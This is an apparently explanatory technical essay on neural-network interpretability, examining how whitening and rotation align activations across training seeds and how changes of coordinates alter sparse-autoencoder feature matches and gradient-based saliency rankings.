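2. The decoder reconstructs the activation as Df + c, where each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature and c is another vector of constants.

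Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any given token. Researchers use these autoencoders because individual features are often easier to interpret than individual units. A feature might be active mainly on legal language. McCann's autoencoders for Pythia had eight features per coordinate, or 4,096 in all.

Explained variance is the R² of the reconstruction, so a perfect score is 1 and a negative score means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the mean. From the end of the third block onwards, seed 1's autoencoder scored below zero on other seeds without rotation. After rotation, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99 everywhere, with the best results in the middle of the network.

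McCann also checked whether the same features were active on the same tokens, by running seed 1's autoencoder on seed 1's own activations and on another seed's rotated activations, then correlating each feature's values across the two runs. The average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of the features correlated above 0.5, compared with at most 8% before rotation.

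A much smaller transformer gave similar results. It has two layers and about 104,000 parameters, and it learned to check sequences of nested brackets. After rotation, explained variance was between 0.976 and 0.990, while feature correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.74.

### Why reconstruction can succeed when features disagree

Feature correlation compares the two runs token by token, whereas explained variance only compares the second run's rotated activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The second run could therefore respond quite differently from the first to every token and still have high explained variance, provided its activations had the kind of distribution that the autoencoder can reconstruct.

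In one of McCann's controls, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the small transformer's activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, almost as high as another seed's rotated activations. The noise carries no information about the input, so a score of 0.98 after rotation is weak evidence that two runs represent the same things. The paper instead presents the result as a sign of how badly transfer fails without rotation, since even noise does better than unrotated activations.

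Explained variance also depends mostly on the strongest directions. If 50 of the 512 directions carried 95% of the variance, an autoencoder could score 0.95 while reconstructing none of the other 462. Features that depend on those weaker directions could then disagree completely.

Sparsity increases the disagreement further. Suppose a feature is active only on the 1% of tokens that score highest along one direction, and that the scores in the two runs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Then only about 38% of the tokens that activate the feature in one run also activate it in the other, and the on-off patterns correlate at about 0.37. A modest feature correlation can therefore occur even when the underlying directions agree fairly well.

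A similar gap appeared between language models trained separately on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used a single rotation to match the activations of each pair of models.

In that 2026 study, the share of activations whose nearest neighbour in the other model was the correct match rose from 0.2% to 88.7%, but the squared error fell by only about 70%, from 2.258 to 0.689. The nearest neighbour can be the correct match even when much of the detail differs, because it only has to be closer than the other candidates.

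### When each run has its own autoencoder

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its own seed, so using one autoencoder for both runs, as above, avoids a further source of disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features recurred across autoencoder seeds.

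The autoencoder's training method also affects how many features recur across seeds. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 49% of the features recurred on Pythia-160M when the autoencoder kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. With a penalty on feature strength, the method McCann used, 77% recurred. Separately trained autoencoders can therefore disagree even when the underlying activations are identical.

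This makes another of McCann's results puzzling. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of the features had a counterpart in the other seed with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the similarity of a feature's best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

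But a large random rotation should move the decoder directions too. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated direction among 4,096 others would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. The reported agreement is also higher than the 77% found for autoencoders trained on a single model, although the criteria for a match may differ. The high agreement could arise if all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training. Comparing each decoder with its starting weights would test this. Until someone makes that comparison, the 99% figure is poor evidence that the seeds learned the same features.

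### Component effects across seeds

McCann also tested whether the same parts of the small transformer matter equally in different seeds. The five seeds in this experiment shared the same fixed input and output weights. McCann took ten components, such as attention heads, replaced the output of one at a time with its average over the data, and recorded how much the loss rose.

The study matched the components of two seeds by searching for the best alignment of their weights. The search could reorder attention heads and MLP units, rescale units, and rotate both the residual stream and the space inside each head. After alignment, the effects in seed 0 correlated with those in the four other seeds at 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52. The outputs of the aligned networks were almost identical to those of seed 0.

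A rotation of the residual stream between runs cannot cause these low correlations, although McCann treats them as a reason to suspect one. When every component reads and writes in rotated coordinates, replacing a head's output with its average changes the loss by the same amount as before. Either the search paired the wrong heads, or the seeds divide the work differently. The second explanation is plausible because seed 0 has heads that partly duplicate each other and heads that it hardly uses, so another run could produce the same outputs with a different division of labour.

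The correlations are imprecise. They rest on ten components, and the effects of seed 0's heads range from 0 to 23, so the most important head strongly influences the result. A rank correlation, or the same experiment on a model with more components, would be more informative.

The paper's abstract also says that rotation transfers steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. But the paper's experiments applied the vectors to other seeds without rotating them. On Pythia, the unrotated vectors disturbed the other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original seed's outputs. The benefit of rotating them is still a prediction, and McCann's blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists it as one.

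### Are the rotations uniformly random?

McCann makes the stronger claim that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from draws from the Haar distribution, the uniform distribution over all rotations. In the blog post, readers are asked to scrutinise this claim in particular. The claim rests mainly on two measurements of each fitted matrix R.

One is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which satisfies

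‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R.

The trace of a uniformly random rotation is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The average over 56 fits (eight pairs of seeds at seven points in the network) was 31.99.

The other measurement is the spectrum of R, its set of eigenvalues. Because R is orthogonal, these are complex numbers of length one, and their angles show how far R turns different planes. Under the uniform distribution, the angles spread almost evenly around the circle. McCann compared the angles with those of simulated random rotations using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was at most 0.0104 in any fit, with p-values of about 1.

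Those p-values are not meaningful, because the test assumes independent observations. The eigenvalue angles of a random rotation repel each other, so they are much more evenly spaced than independent draws. Independent angles would typically give a gap of about 0.04 here. More evenly spaced angles would give a smaller gap, and so a p-value of 1 in every case. The test would also reject only if the gap exceeded about 0.06, so roughly 30 of the 512 angles could take any values without causing a rejection.

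Evenly spaced eigenvalues would not prove that R is random. The matrix that moves each coordinate to the next position and the last to the first is not random, yet its trace is zero and its eigenvalues are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann checked that no simple reordering of coordinates comes close to R, but the same cyclic shift in a different set of axes would usually be far from any such reordering too.

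Noise largely determines the fitted rotation in directions with little variance, so these directions could produce most of the observed spectrum. *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime* (2019) explains that when noise is strong enough, data generated with two different rotations become indistinguishable, so no method can recover the true rotation.

Suppose the data determine R along 50 strong directions and noise determines it along the other 462. If the strong directions stayed in place, the trace would be about 50 and the distance from the identity about 30.4, clearly below the reported value. So the measurements rule out this many strong directions keeping the same coordinates across seeds. If they instead moved in some fixed, orderly way that left none in place, the distance would be about 32 and the spectrum would look almost uniform.

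*Approximate Message Passing algorithms for rotationally invariant matrices* (2020) shows that a uniformly random orthogonal matrix constrained to map k given directions to k given targets is still uniformly random on the remaining dimensions. This random part can dominate the spectrum even if the matrix acts in an orderly way on the first k directions.

McCann describes the activations before the first block as extremely low-rank, which means that much of the rotation there is poorly determined. Yet the fits at that point pass the spectrum test as easily as the others, which suggests that a fit can pass even when the data don't determine the rotation well. Aligning one run with another whose inputs have been shuffled would probably give a similar spectrum, even though the two sets of activations would be unrelated.

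It is still reasonable to expect random orientation. Gaussian initial weights have no preferred direction, so the relative rotation between two runs would be exactly uniform if training worked the same way in any rotated coordinate system. But optimisers such as AdamW depend on the choice of coordinates, and Sweeney's results on signs and reordering suggest that some individual coordinates correspond across seeds. How far the rotation departs from uniform is therefore an open question, and the full spectrum is a poor way to measure this.

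A better test would leave out the weak directions. A researcher could take the 50 strongest principal directions of each run and measure, before alignment, what share of one set's squared length lies in the space spanned by the other. For randomly oriented runs with 512 coordinates, this share would average 50/512, or about 10%. A clearly higher share across many pairs of seeds would show that training favours some directions over others.

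## How does a change of coordinates alter a saliency score and its rank?

If a change of coordinates multiplies a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, it multiplies the gradients by that matrix's inverse transpose, so a different hidden coordinate can rank first even though the network's outputs stay the same. Rotation doesn't change the ranking of whole tokens or examples by gradient length, because it preserves length, but whitening can. Saliency scores for pixels don't depend on the hidden coordinates.

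### Activations and gradients change in opposite ways

If a unit's activation doubles and its outgoing weight halves, the output stays the same but its gradient with respect to that activation halves. Similarly, cloth that costs 3 dollars per metre costs 0.03 dollars per centimetre.

For the general rule, let h be the column of activations for one input and g the column of gradients, so that g_j is the rate at which the output changes with h_j. A small change δ in the activations changes the output by about gᵀδ. In new coordinates h′ = Dh, where D is invertible, the same change is Dδ. The new gradient g′ has to give the same change in output, so

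g′ᵀDδ = gᵀδ for every δ, and therefore g′ = (D⁻¹)ᵀg.

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) gives the same rule for nonlinear changes of coordinates, replacing D with the matrix of partial derivatives at each input. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) applies the rule to a network's weights.

For the alignment procedure, the rule works out as follows.

1. Centring subtracts a constant from the activations and leaves the gradient unchanged.
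2. Whitening multiplies the activations by S^(−1/2), so it multiplies the gradient by S^(1/2).
3. Aligning run A to run B multiplies run A's whitened activations, written as columns, by Qᵀ. The transposed inverse of an orthogonal matrix is the matrix itself, so the gradient is also multiplied by Qᵀ.

Run A's gradient in the shared coordinates is therefore QᵀS^(1/2)g, where S is run A's covariance matrix.

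A raw gradient measures how much the output changes when the activation moves by one unit, while a whitened gradient measures the change per standard deviation. In Cain's digit classifier, whitening multiplies the gradient by about 6 along the strongest direction and by about 0.12 along the weakest. Whitening therefore gives weak directions more influence when comparing activations but less when comparing gradients.

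One easy mistake is to take absolute values before aligning. In the four-point example, the whitened gradients (3, 2) and (3, −2) have the same absolute values, but Qᵀ maps them to (0.71, 3.54) and (3.54, 0.71), so absolute values must be taken after alignment. Another is to use mismatched matrices for activations and gradients. If a small constant ε stabilises the whitening, the gradient must be multiplied by (S + εI)^(1/2), not S^(1/2). With ε = 0.015, the stabilised factor makes the gradient along the digit classifier's weakest direction 41% larger than exact whitening would.

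A researcher can do this without changing the network, either by multiplying ordinary gradients by these matrices or by inserting a "virtual" layer that leaves the function unchanged and reading the gradient there. *There and Back Again* (2020) uses virtual identity layers to calculate gradient times activation anywhere in a convolutional network.

### The four points again

Suppose both runs in the four-point example compute three times the first feature plus twice the second. The outputs for the four inputs are 5, 1, −1 and −5. Run A stores the first feature at three times its size, so its gradients are 3/3 = 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Run B mixes the features, and its gradients are 0.5 and 2.5. The first input has activations (0, 2) in run B, so its output is 0.5 × 0 + 2.5 × 2 = 5, which matches the value above.

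| Coordinates | Gradient in run A | Gradient in run B | Top coordinate in A | Top coordinate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) | 2 | 2 |
| Whitened | (3, 2) | (0.71, 3.54) | 1 | 2 |
| Aligned, run B as reference | (0.71, 3.54) | (0.71, 3.54) | 2 | 2 |
| Aligned, run A as reference | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The raw rankings agree only because run A stores the first feature at a larger scale, which shrinks that feature's gradient and puts coordinate 2 first. Whitening removes this effect and reverses run A's ranking. In run B it multiplies both gradients by √2, so run B's ranking stays the same and the two runs now disagree. The rotation then makes the two runs' gradients identical.

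However, the coordinate that ranks first depends on the reference run. With run A as the reference, the coordinates are the two features, and the first matters more. With run B as the reference, coordinate 1 is the difference between the features divided by √2, and coordinate 2 is their sum divided by √2. The output depends mostly on the sum, so coordinate 2 ranks first, though both rankings describe the same function correctly.

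A different reference run could produce any other ranking, because rotation can turn a gradient into any vector of the same length. The length here is √13 ≈ 3.61, so some set of axes would give (3.61, 0) and another would give (2.55, 2.55).

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) chooses the axes differently, by rotating a layer so that relevance to the prediction is concentrated in a few subspaces for some inputs, while total relevance stays balanced across the subspaces. The axes then come from what the network uses rather than from another training run. The optimisation has no closed-form solution and starts from a random rotation, so a researcher would need to check that repeated runs of it find the same subspaces.

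Statisticians have used whitened gradients to rank variables in linear regression. *High-Dimensional Regression and Variable Selection Using CAR Scores* (Zuber and Strimmer, 2010) standardises the variables, whitens them, and scores each by its correlation with the outcome. The squared scores add up to the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. For a linear readout, dividing the whitened gradient by the output's standard deviation gives the same kind of score. In the example, the two axes account for 69% and 31% of the output's variance in run A's coordinates and 4% and 96% in run B's, so the split depends on the choice of axes, although the total is always 100%.

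### Gradient times activation

Multiplying each gradient by its activation estimates how much that coordinate contributes to the output. For the first input, the products are (3, 2) in run A and (0, 5) in run B. Whitening changes neither pair because it only rescales the units here, and any factor that multiplies an activation also divides its gradient. If the units were correlated, whitening would also mix them, and the products could change.

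Rotation changes the products even in this simple case. After alignment, both runs have products (0, 5) if run B is the reference and (3, 2) if run A is the reference.

The sum of the products is 5 throughout. No invertible linear change can alter it, because the two factors cancel:

g′ᵀh′ = gᵀD⁻¹Dh = gᵀh.

Centring the activations can change a gradient-times-activation score and its rank. If g is the gradient, h the activation and μ the mean activation, centring changes the score from gᵀh to gᵀ(h − μ). The amount subtracted, gᵀμ, can vary between inputs. For example, if the mean activation is (1.5, 0), a token with gradient (1, 0) and activation (2, 0) scores 2 before centring and 0.5 after it. A token with gradient (0, 1) and activation (0, 1) scores 1 both before and after, so the ranking reverses.

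Saliency methods for images have a similar problem. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), adding a constant to every input leaves plain gradients unchanged but can change integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Shifting the baseline by the same constant would solve the problem by keeping that difference the same.

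Attribution patching, a common way to find which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, already uses a difference between activations. A researcher runs the model on two matched prompts, for example with one name swapped, and records the activations a and a + δ. The score gᵀδ estimates how much the output would change if the second activation replaced the first. A constant shift cancels in δ, so centring doesn't change this score either.

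*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats single neurons, attention heads and positions in the residual stream as possible components. The score of a head or position is a sum over all its coordinates, so linear changes of those coordinates do not affect it. A neuron's score is the single product g_jδ_j, which a rotation can change. The method can therefore give scores that are comparable across seeds for heads but not for neurons.

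A score can be independent of coordinates and still be inaccurate. Attribution patching treats the rest of the network as linear, and Zhang and Wang show that most of its error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the patched component. They add a correction, ½δᵀKδ, where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Linear changes of coordinates don't affect this term either, so two runs with the same function would need the same correction. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

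The table shows which changes of coordinates can affect a ranking. The ranked items are hidden coordinates for one input in the first two rows, pixels in the last row, and tokens or examples in the other rows.

| Score | Constant shift | Rescaling each unit | Rotation | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude per coordinate | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Gradient times activation per coordinate | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
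| Sum of gradient times activation | Can change | Same | Same | Can change, through centring only |
| Length of the gradient (L2 norm) | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Sum of gradient magnitudes (L1 norm) | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Gradient for each pixel | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Ranking tokens by the length of their gradient

A token's hidden state has many coordinates, so ranking tokens requires combining each token's gradients into one number. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and note that earlier work used the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Rotating the coordinates leaves the L2 norm unchanged but can change the L1 norm, and with it the ranking. Suppose two tokens have gradients (3, 0) and (2, 2). Their L2 norms are 3 and 2.83 in any rotated coordinates,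 so the first token always ranks first. Their L1 norms are 3 and 4, which puts the second token first, but after a 45-degree rotation they are 4.24 and 2.83, which puts the first token first.

Multiplying the gradient elementwise by the activation before taking the L2 norm also makes the score depend on rotation. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) uses such a score to set how strongly reinforcement learning adjusts each token of a model's answer. For a token with gradient (1, 1) and embedding (1, 1), the score is 1.41, but it becomes 2 after both are rotated by 45 degrees. The method improved accuracy on mathematics problems by an average of 3.6 percentage points over training without this weighting, so a coordinate-dependent score can be useful within one model even though it is unsuitable for comparing two.

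Whitening can also change rankings by L2 norm. Suppose later layers are nonlinear, so the gradient varies between tokens, and two tokens have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 3) in run A of the four-point example. If run B computes the same function, its gradients for these tokens are (3, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5).

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, raw | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Run B, raw | 4.24 | 2.12 | 1 |
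| Both runs, whitened | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Here the raw rankings differ even though the function is the same, and whitening makes them match. No Procrustes step is needed because rotation doesn't change the norms.

Whitening makes the score independent of the coordinates because the squared norm of the whitened gradient is gᵀSg. Under a change of coordinates D, the covariance S becomes DSDᵀ, which cancels the change in the gradient. The raw squared norm is gᵀIg, and the identity matrix does not change with the coordinates, so there is no matching cancellation. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) makes the same point about adjusting a model's activations. The adjustment depends on a reference matrix for measuring length. Transforming that matrix along with the coordinates preserves the adjustment, but resetting it to the identity does not.

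The whitened norm is the standard deviation the output would have if the gradient stayed constant and the activation varied around this token as much as it does across the dataset. This makes it a reasonable default for comparing tokens across seeds. The raw norm is more appropriate for measuring how the output responds to a disturbance of fixed size in a network's own coordinates.

Upper bounds built from gradient norms have the same weakness. Liu and Chu consider two prompts with the same meaning and bound the difference in the log probability of the next token by the gradient norm times the distance between the prompts' hidden states. In the four-point example, moving from the second input to the first raises the output by 4 in both runs, but the bound is 4.47 in run A and 7.21 in run B. Liu and Chu find that their bound grows from early to late layers and take this as a reason why language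 models are sensitive to wording. Part of the growth could come from differences in how the layers stretch their activations. Repeating the calculation in whitened coordinates would test this.

Ahnouch and Elaachak found that whitening can reverse a ranking of examples by activation length. They measured how unusual each image was by its average distance from its 20 nearest neighbours. Unusual images tended to have shorter activation vectors before whitening, with correlations between −0.66 and −0.09 across models, and longer ones afterwards, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.93. These results don't show how often whitening reverses gradient rankings in trained networks, because whitening amplifies the strong directions of a gradient, not the weak ones.

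### Can the same function have any ranking?

Similarly, scaling an attention head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c leaves its output unchanged, because the head multiplies queries by keys to determine which tokens to attend to. The gradient for the query weights changes by a factor of 1/c and the gradient for the key weights by c. If both gradients have norm 1 at c = 1, their combined norm increases from 1.41 to about 10 at c = 10.

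Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that these rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient norm if no gradient is zero. Each head's score can be made arbitrarily large without affecting the others, so one can start with the head that should rank last and raise each subsequent head's score above the previous one.

Kim then rescaled the heads of trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and compared the head rankings from before and after. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the two rankings had a median of one head in common among their top three. In a sentiment classifier based on the language model ELECTRA, removing the 22 heads ranked lowest before rescaling left an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, while removing the 22 ranked lowest after rescaling left 94.84%. The two sets of removed heads differed in only four heads.

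These experiments show that networks that compute the same function can have different gradient rankings, but they don't show how much rankings differ between seeds, since Kim chose the rescalings. In the eight public models that Kim checked, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 balanced the paired weights, so training seems to keep their scales fairly similar. Still, rescalings that Kim classes as mild changed the accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points on one dataset, but by less than one point on another.

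Three alternatives gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests:

- removing a head and measuring how much the output changes
- multiplying the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient
- rescaling the paired weights to equal norms before computing gradients

The last of the three is a gauge fix, which does for attention weights what whitening does for the scale of activations. None of the three guarantees a good choice of heads. Kim points out that pruning can still damage a model even when it selects the same heads in both versions.

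### Pixels and input tokens

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on the function that the whole network computes. Backpropagation calculates this gradient through the hidden layers, but any change of hidden coordinates cancels, just as it does in the sum of gradient times activation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input should give the same explanation.

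Plain gradients and integrated gradients have this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it also holds for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it because they pass scores backwards through the layers using rules that replace the true derivatives, and the chain rule does not generally hold for these rules. Two implementations of the same function can therefore get different pixel scores, and aligning their hidden layers afterwards would not change those scores.

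Researchers can compare pixel scores across seeds directly if the saliency method is implementation-invariant. If two networks give different gradients for the same image, they compute different functions near that image, so a rotation of the hidden-layer coordinates cannot explain the difference.

In language models, the input consists of tokens, but the gradient is usually taken with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model. Each run learns its own embeddings, so this gradient depends on that run's coordinates. Its L2 norm doesn't change when the embeddings are rotated, but it can change when they are stretched. The sum of gradient times embedding doesn't change in either case. The L2 norm is directly comparable across runs if they share the same frozen embeddings. Deleting a token and recording the change in the output gives a score that doesn't depend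 on coordinates.

### Whitening during training

Whitening a finished network for comparison cannot make its pixel saliency maps any clearer, because it leaves the function unchanged. Whitening a layer during training can, because the network may learn a different function. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, do this to get sharper maps. They argue that correlated features spread the gradient over redundant directions and blur the result. Their method repeats these steps for each batch of images:

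1. Split the features of a hidden layer into groups of 64 and apply ZCA whitening within each group.
2. Classify the images from the whitened features.
3. Use gradients to find the least important 25% of each input and mask it.
4. Update the weights to reduce classification errors, differences between the predictions for the original and masked images, and remaining correlations between features.

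Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the maps on handwritten digits by removing more and more of each image according to its saliency scores and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster. The area was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for an earlier method that masks inputs without whitening, and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor.

The SaliencyDecor paper concludes that its method identifies important pixels more precisely. But each result comes from a different network, and accuracy would also fall faster in a network that is less robust to missing pixels. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would help separate the two explanations.

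Whitening alone did not produce SaliencyDecor's accuracy gains. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 94.59% with ordinary training, 92.77% with masking alone, 81.40% with whitening alone, and 95.12% with SaliencyDecor. This comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether whitening alone would sharpen the saliency maps.

Networks trained this way would still need alignment before anyone could compare their hidden coordinates across seeds. Whitening within groups leaves correlations between groups, and the whitened features of two runs can still differ by a rotation. In the version for vision transformers, the classifier uses the original features, and the whitened copy is only for calculating a training penalty. The layer a researcher records from such a model may therefore not be white.

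## Does alignment make saliency rankings agree across seeds?

Alignment should make saliency rankings of hidden coordinates agree better across seeds, because it removes the mismatch between the coordinates. However, no published study appears to report how well these rankings agree before and after whitening and Procrustes alignment, so the expectations below for hidden coordinates are inferred from mathematics and related experiments. Aligning hidden layers cannot make rankings of pixels or other inputs agree better, because inputs already correspond between runs. Several studies found that these input rankings differ a great deal between seeds.

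### The missing experiment

Li and Ni came closest to testing whether alignment makes saliency rankings agree when they aligned the last hidden layers of their ResNet-18 networks, but they compared activations, not gradients. The gradient of a class's score with respect to that layer is the class's row of output weights, so it is the same for every image. On CIFAR-100, each run would give 100 rankings of the layer's 512 coordinates, one per class. They provide a script that retrains the three networks and extracts their activations, so comparing the rankings after alignment would take little extra work.

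Two runs can have matching activations but different gradients, because they can weight the same features differently. In the last hidden layer, though, similar outputs limit how different the weights can be. Suppose the whitened and aligned activations z are identical in both runs, and the runs compute a class's score as w_a·z and w_b·z, plus constants. The gradients of the scores with respect to z are then w_a and w_b. Because z has identity covariance, the covariance of the two scores is w_a·w_b, and their standard deviations are the lengths of w_a and w_b. The correlation between the scores therefore equals the cosine between the whitened gradients. Real activations match imperfectly, which weakens this relationship. In earlier layers it can fail completely, because two nonlinear functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes.

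Other studies use some of the same methods. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) whitens independently trained CLIP models, fits one rotation between them, and tests whether a linear classifier trained on one model works on the other. The classifier's weights are the gradient of its score, so the test is relevant here, but it measures accuracy rather than rank agreement. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* combines 16 saliency methods with five kinds of whitening and finds that the benefit varies greatly between methods and architectures. It evaluates whether explanations are correct, not whether two seeds give the same one. McCann's correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 between aligned transformers are for the effects of whole components, not single coordinates.

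### How to measure rank agreement

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores in two lists. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and δ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Kendall's correlation is the share of item pairs that are in the same order in both lists, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Both measures range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical rankings, and average zero for unrelated rankings.

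Top-k measures use only the k highest-scoring items in each list. The overlap fraction is the number of items in both top-k lists, divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the same number by the number of items in at least one list. Two top-50 lists with 25 items in common have an overlap fraction of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 25/75, or 0.33. Kim, for example, reports the overlap fraction, so those figures are not comparable with Jaccard indices from other papers.

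Suppose one run ranks five coordinates in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks differ by one, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in opposite orders, so Kendall's correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both runs have the same two coordinates in the top two, but each ranks a different one first.

Chance agreement is not zero for top-k measures. If each list is a random choice of k coordinates out of d, a coordinate in the first list has probability k/d of being in the second, so the lists share k²/d coordinates on average. The Jaccard index is then about

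(k²/d)/(2k − k²/d) = k/(2d − k).

For k = 50 and d = 512, two random lists share about five coordinates on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.05. The number shared has a standard deviation of about two, so nine shared coordinates would be unusual by chance, though the Jaccard index would be only 0.10. Spearman's correlation between unrelated lists has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). This is 0.04 for 512 coordinates but 0.33 for ten components, so a correlation between rankings of a few attention heads is weak evidence of agreement.

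A low Jaccard index can therefore still be strong evidence that sets overlap more than chance would predict. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), the sets of neurons that helped detect text from different AI models had an average Jaccard index of 0.073. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the same 9,216 neurons, would have averaged about 0.003.

Agreement between seeds also has a ceiling below 1, because a ranking computed from a sample of inputs is noisy even within one network. *RACE* (2026) ranked the neurons of the language model Qwen3-4B on subsets of 378 programming problems and compared each result with the ranking from the full set. For the top 1% of MLP neurons, the Jaccard index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.71 with 50 and 0.82 with 100. These figures slightly overstate how reliable the small samples are, since every subset is also part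 of the full set. A stricter check is to rank the coordinates of one run on two separate halves of the inputs. If those two rankings have a Jaccard index of 0.6, an index of 0.5 between seeds is close to the highest one could expect.

### Zeros, ties and signs can imitate agreement

Whether two saliency maps appear to agree can depend on the measure used to compare them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, working back from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that hardly changes when all the learned weights are replaced cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradients changed, but for integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. Without absolute values, the correlation fell to zero almost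 as soon as the top layers were random.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to that paper, traced the high correlations on handwritten digits to shared zeros. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Suppose a share z of the items scores zero in both lists, all other scores are positive, and these are unrelated between the lists. If tied items receive their average rank, Spearman's correlation works out as

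3z/(3z + (1 − z)²).

If the same items have zero saliency in both networks and the remaining items are ranked independently, the expected Spearman correlation, with tied ranks averaged, is 0.86 when half of the items are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. In the second case, two networks with unrelated rankings of the nonzero items would seem to agree almost perfectly.

Leaving out the black pixels reduced the correlation only to about 0.4. A pixel's brightness is a factor in its score and is the same for both networks, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores in both. Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation of 0.42 when they multiplied the same image by two sets of random numbers. Keeping the signs of the scores removed the remaining agreement.

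Hidden coordinates have the same problem when their scores are exactly zero in both runs. Most features of a single sparse autoencoder applied to two aligned runs are inactive for any given token, so their gradient-times-activation scores are zero. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compares saliency methods on autoencoder features, avoids inflated correlations by leaving out features with zero scores.

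Tied scores can also inflate top-k overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, picked the ten most important of 1,024 attention heads in two versions of a transformer, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But the scores were counts of connections, and many heads had equal counts. The software resolved ties by taking the heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the index dropped to 0.028. A different scoring method that produced no ties at the cutoff gave 0.006, about the chance level.

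Gradients rarely tie exactly, so the handling of ties matters mostly for counts, rounded scores and zeros. A researcher can break ties at random many times and report the average, or use a rank correlation that corrects for ties.

### Rankings depend on the axes even after alignment

Alignment puts the runs on the reference run's axes, but rotating two aligned runs by the same matrix R would match them equally well. This rotation preserves the cosine between their gradients, since (Rg_a)·(Rg_b) = g_a·g_b and the gradients' lengths don't change, but it can greatly change how well their saliency rankings agree.

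Suppose the aligned gradients for one input are (3, 1) in run a and (1, 3) in run b. Ranked by magnitude, coordinate 1 comes first in run a and coordinate 2 comes first in run b. Rotating both gradients clockwise by 45 degrees gives (2.83, −1.41) and (2.83, 1.41), so coordinate 1 now ranks first in both runs. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.6 before and after the rotation.

The effect can be even larger in a wide layer. Suppose one of 512 coordinates accounts for 95% of the squared length of both gradients, with the same sign, and the other 511 are unrelated between the runs. The cosine is about 0.95, but Spearman's correlation is close to zero because it gives the one important coordinate no more weight than any other. Applying the same random rotation to both runs spreads the shared part over all coordinates and raises Spearman's correlation to about 0.95, even though the runs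 are no more alike than before.

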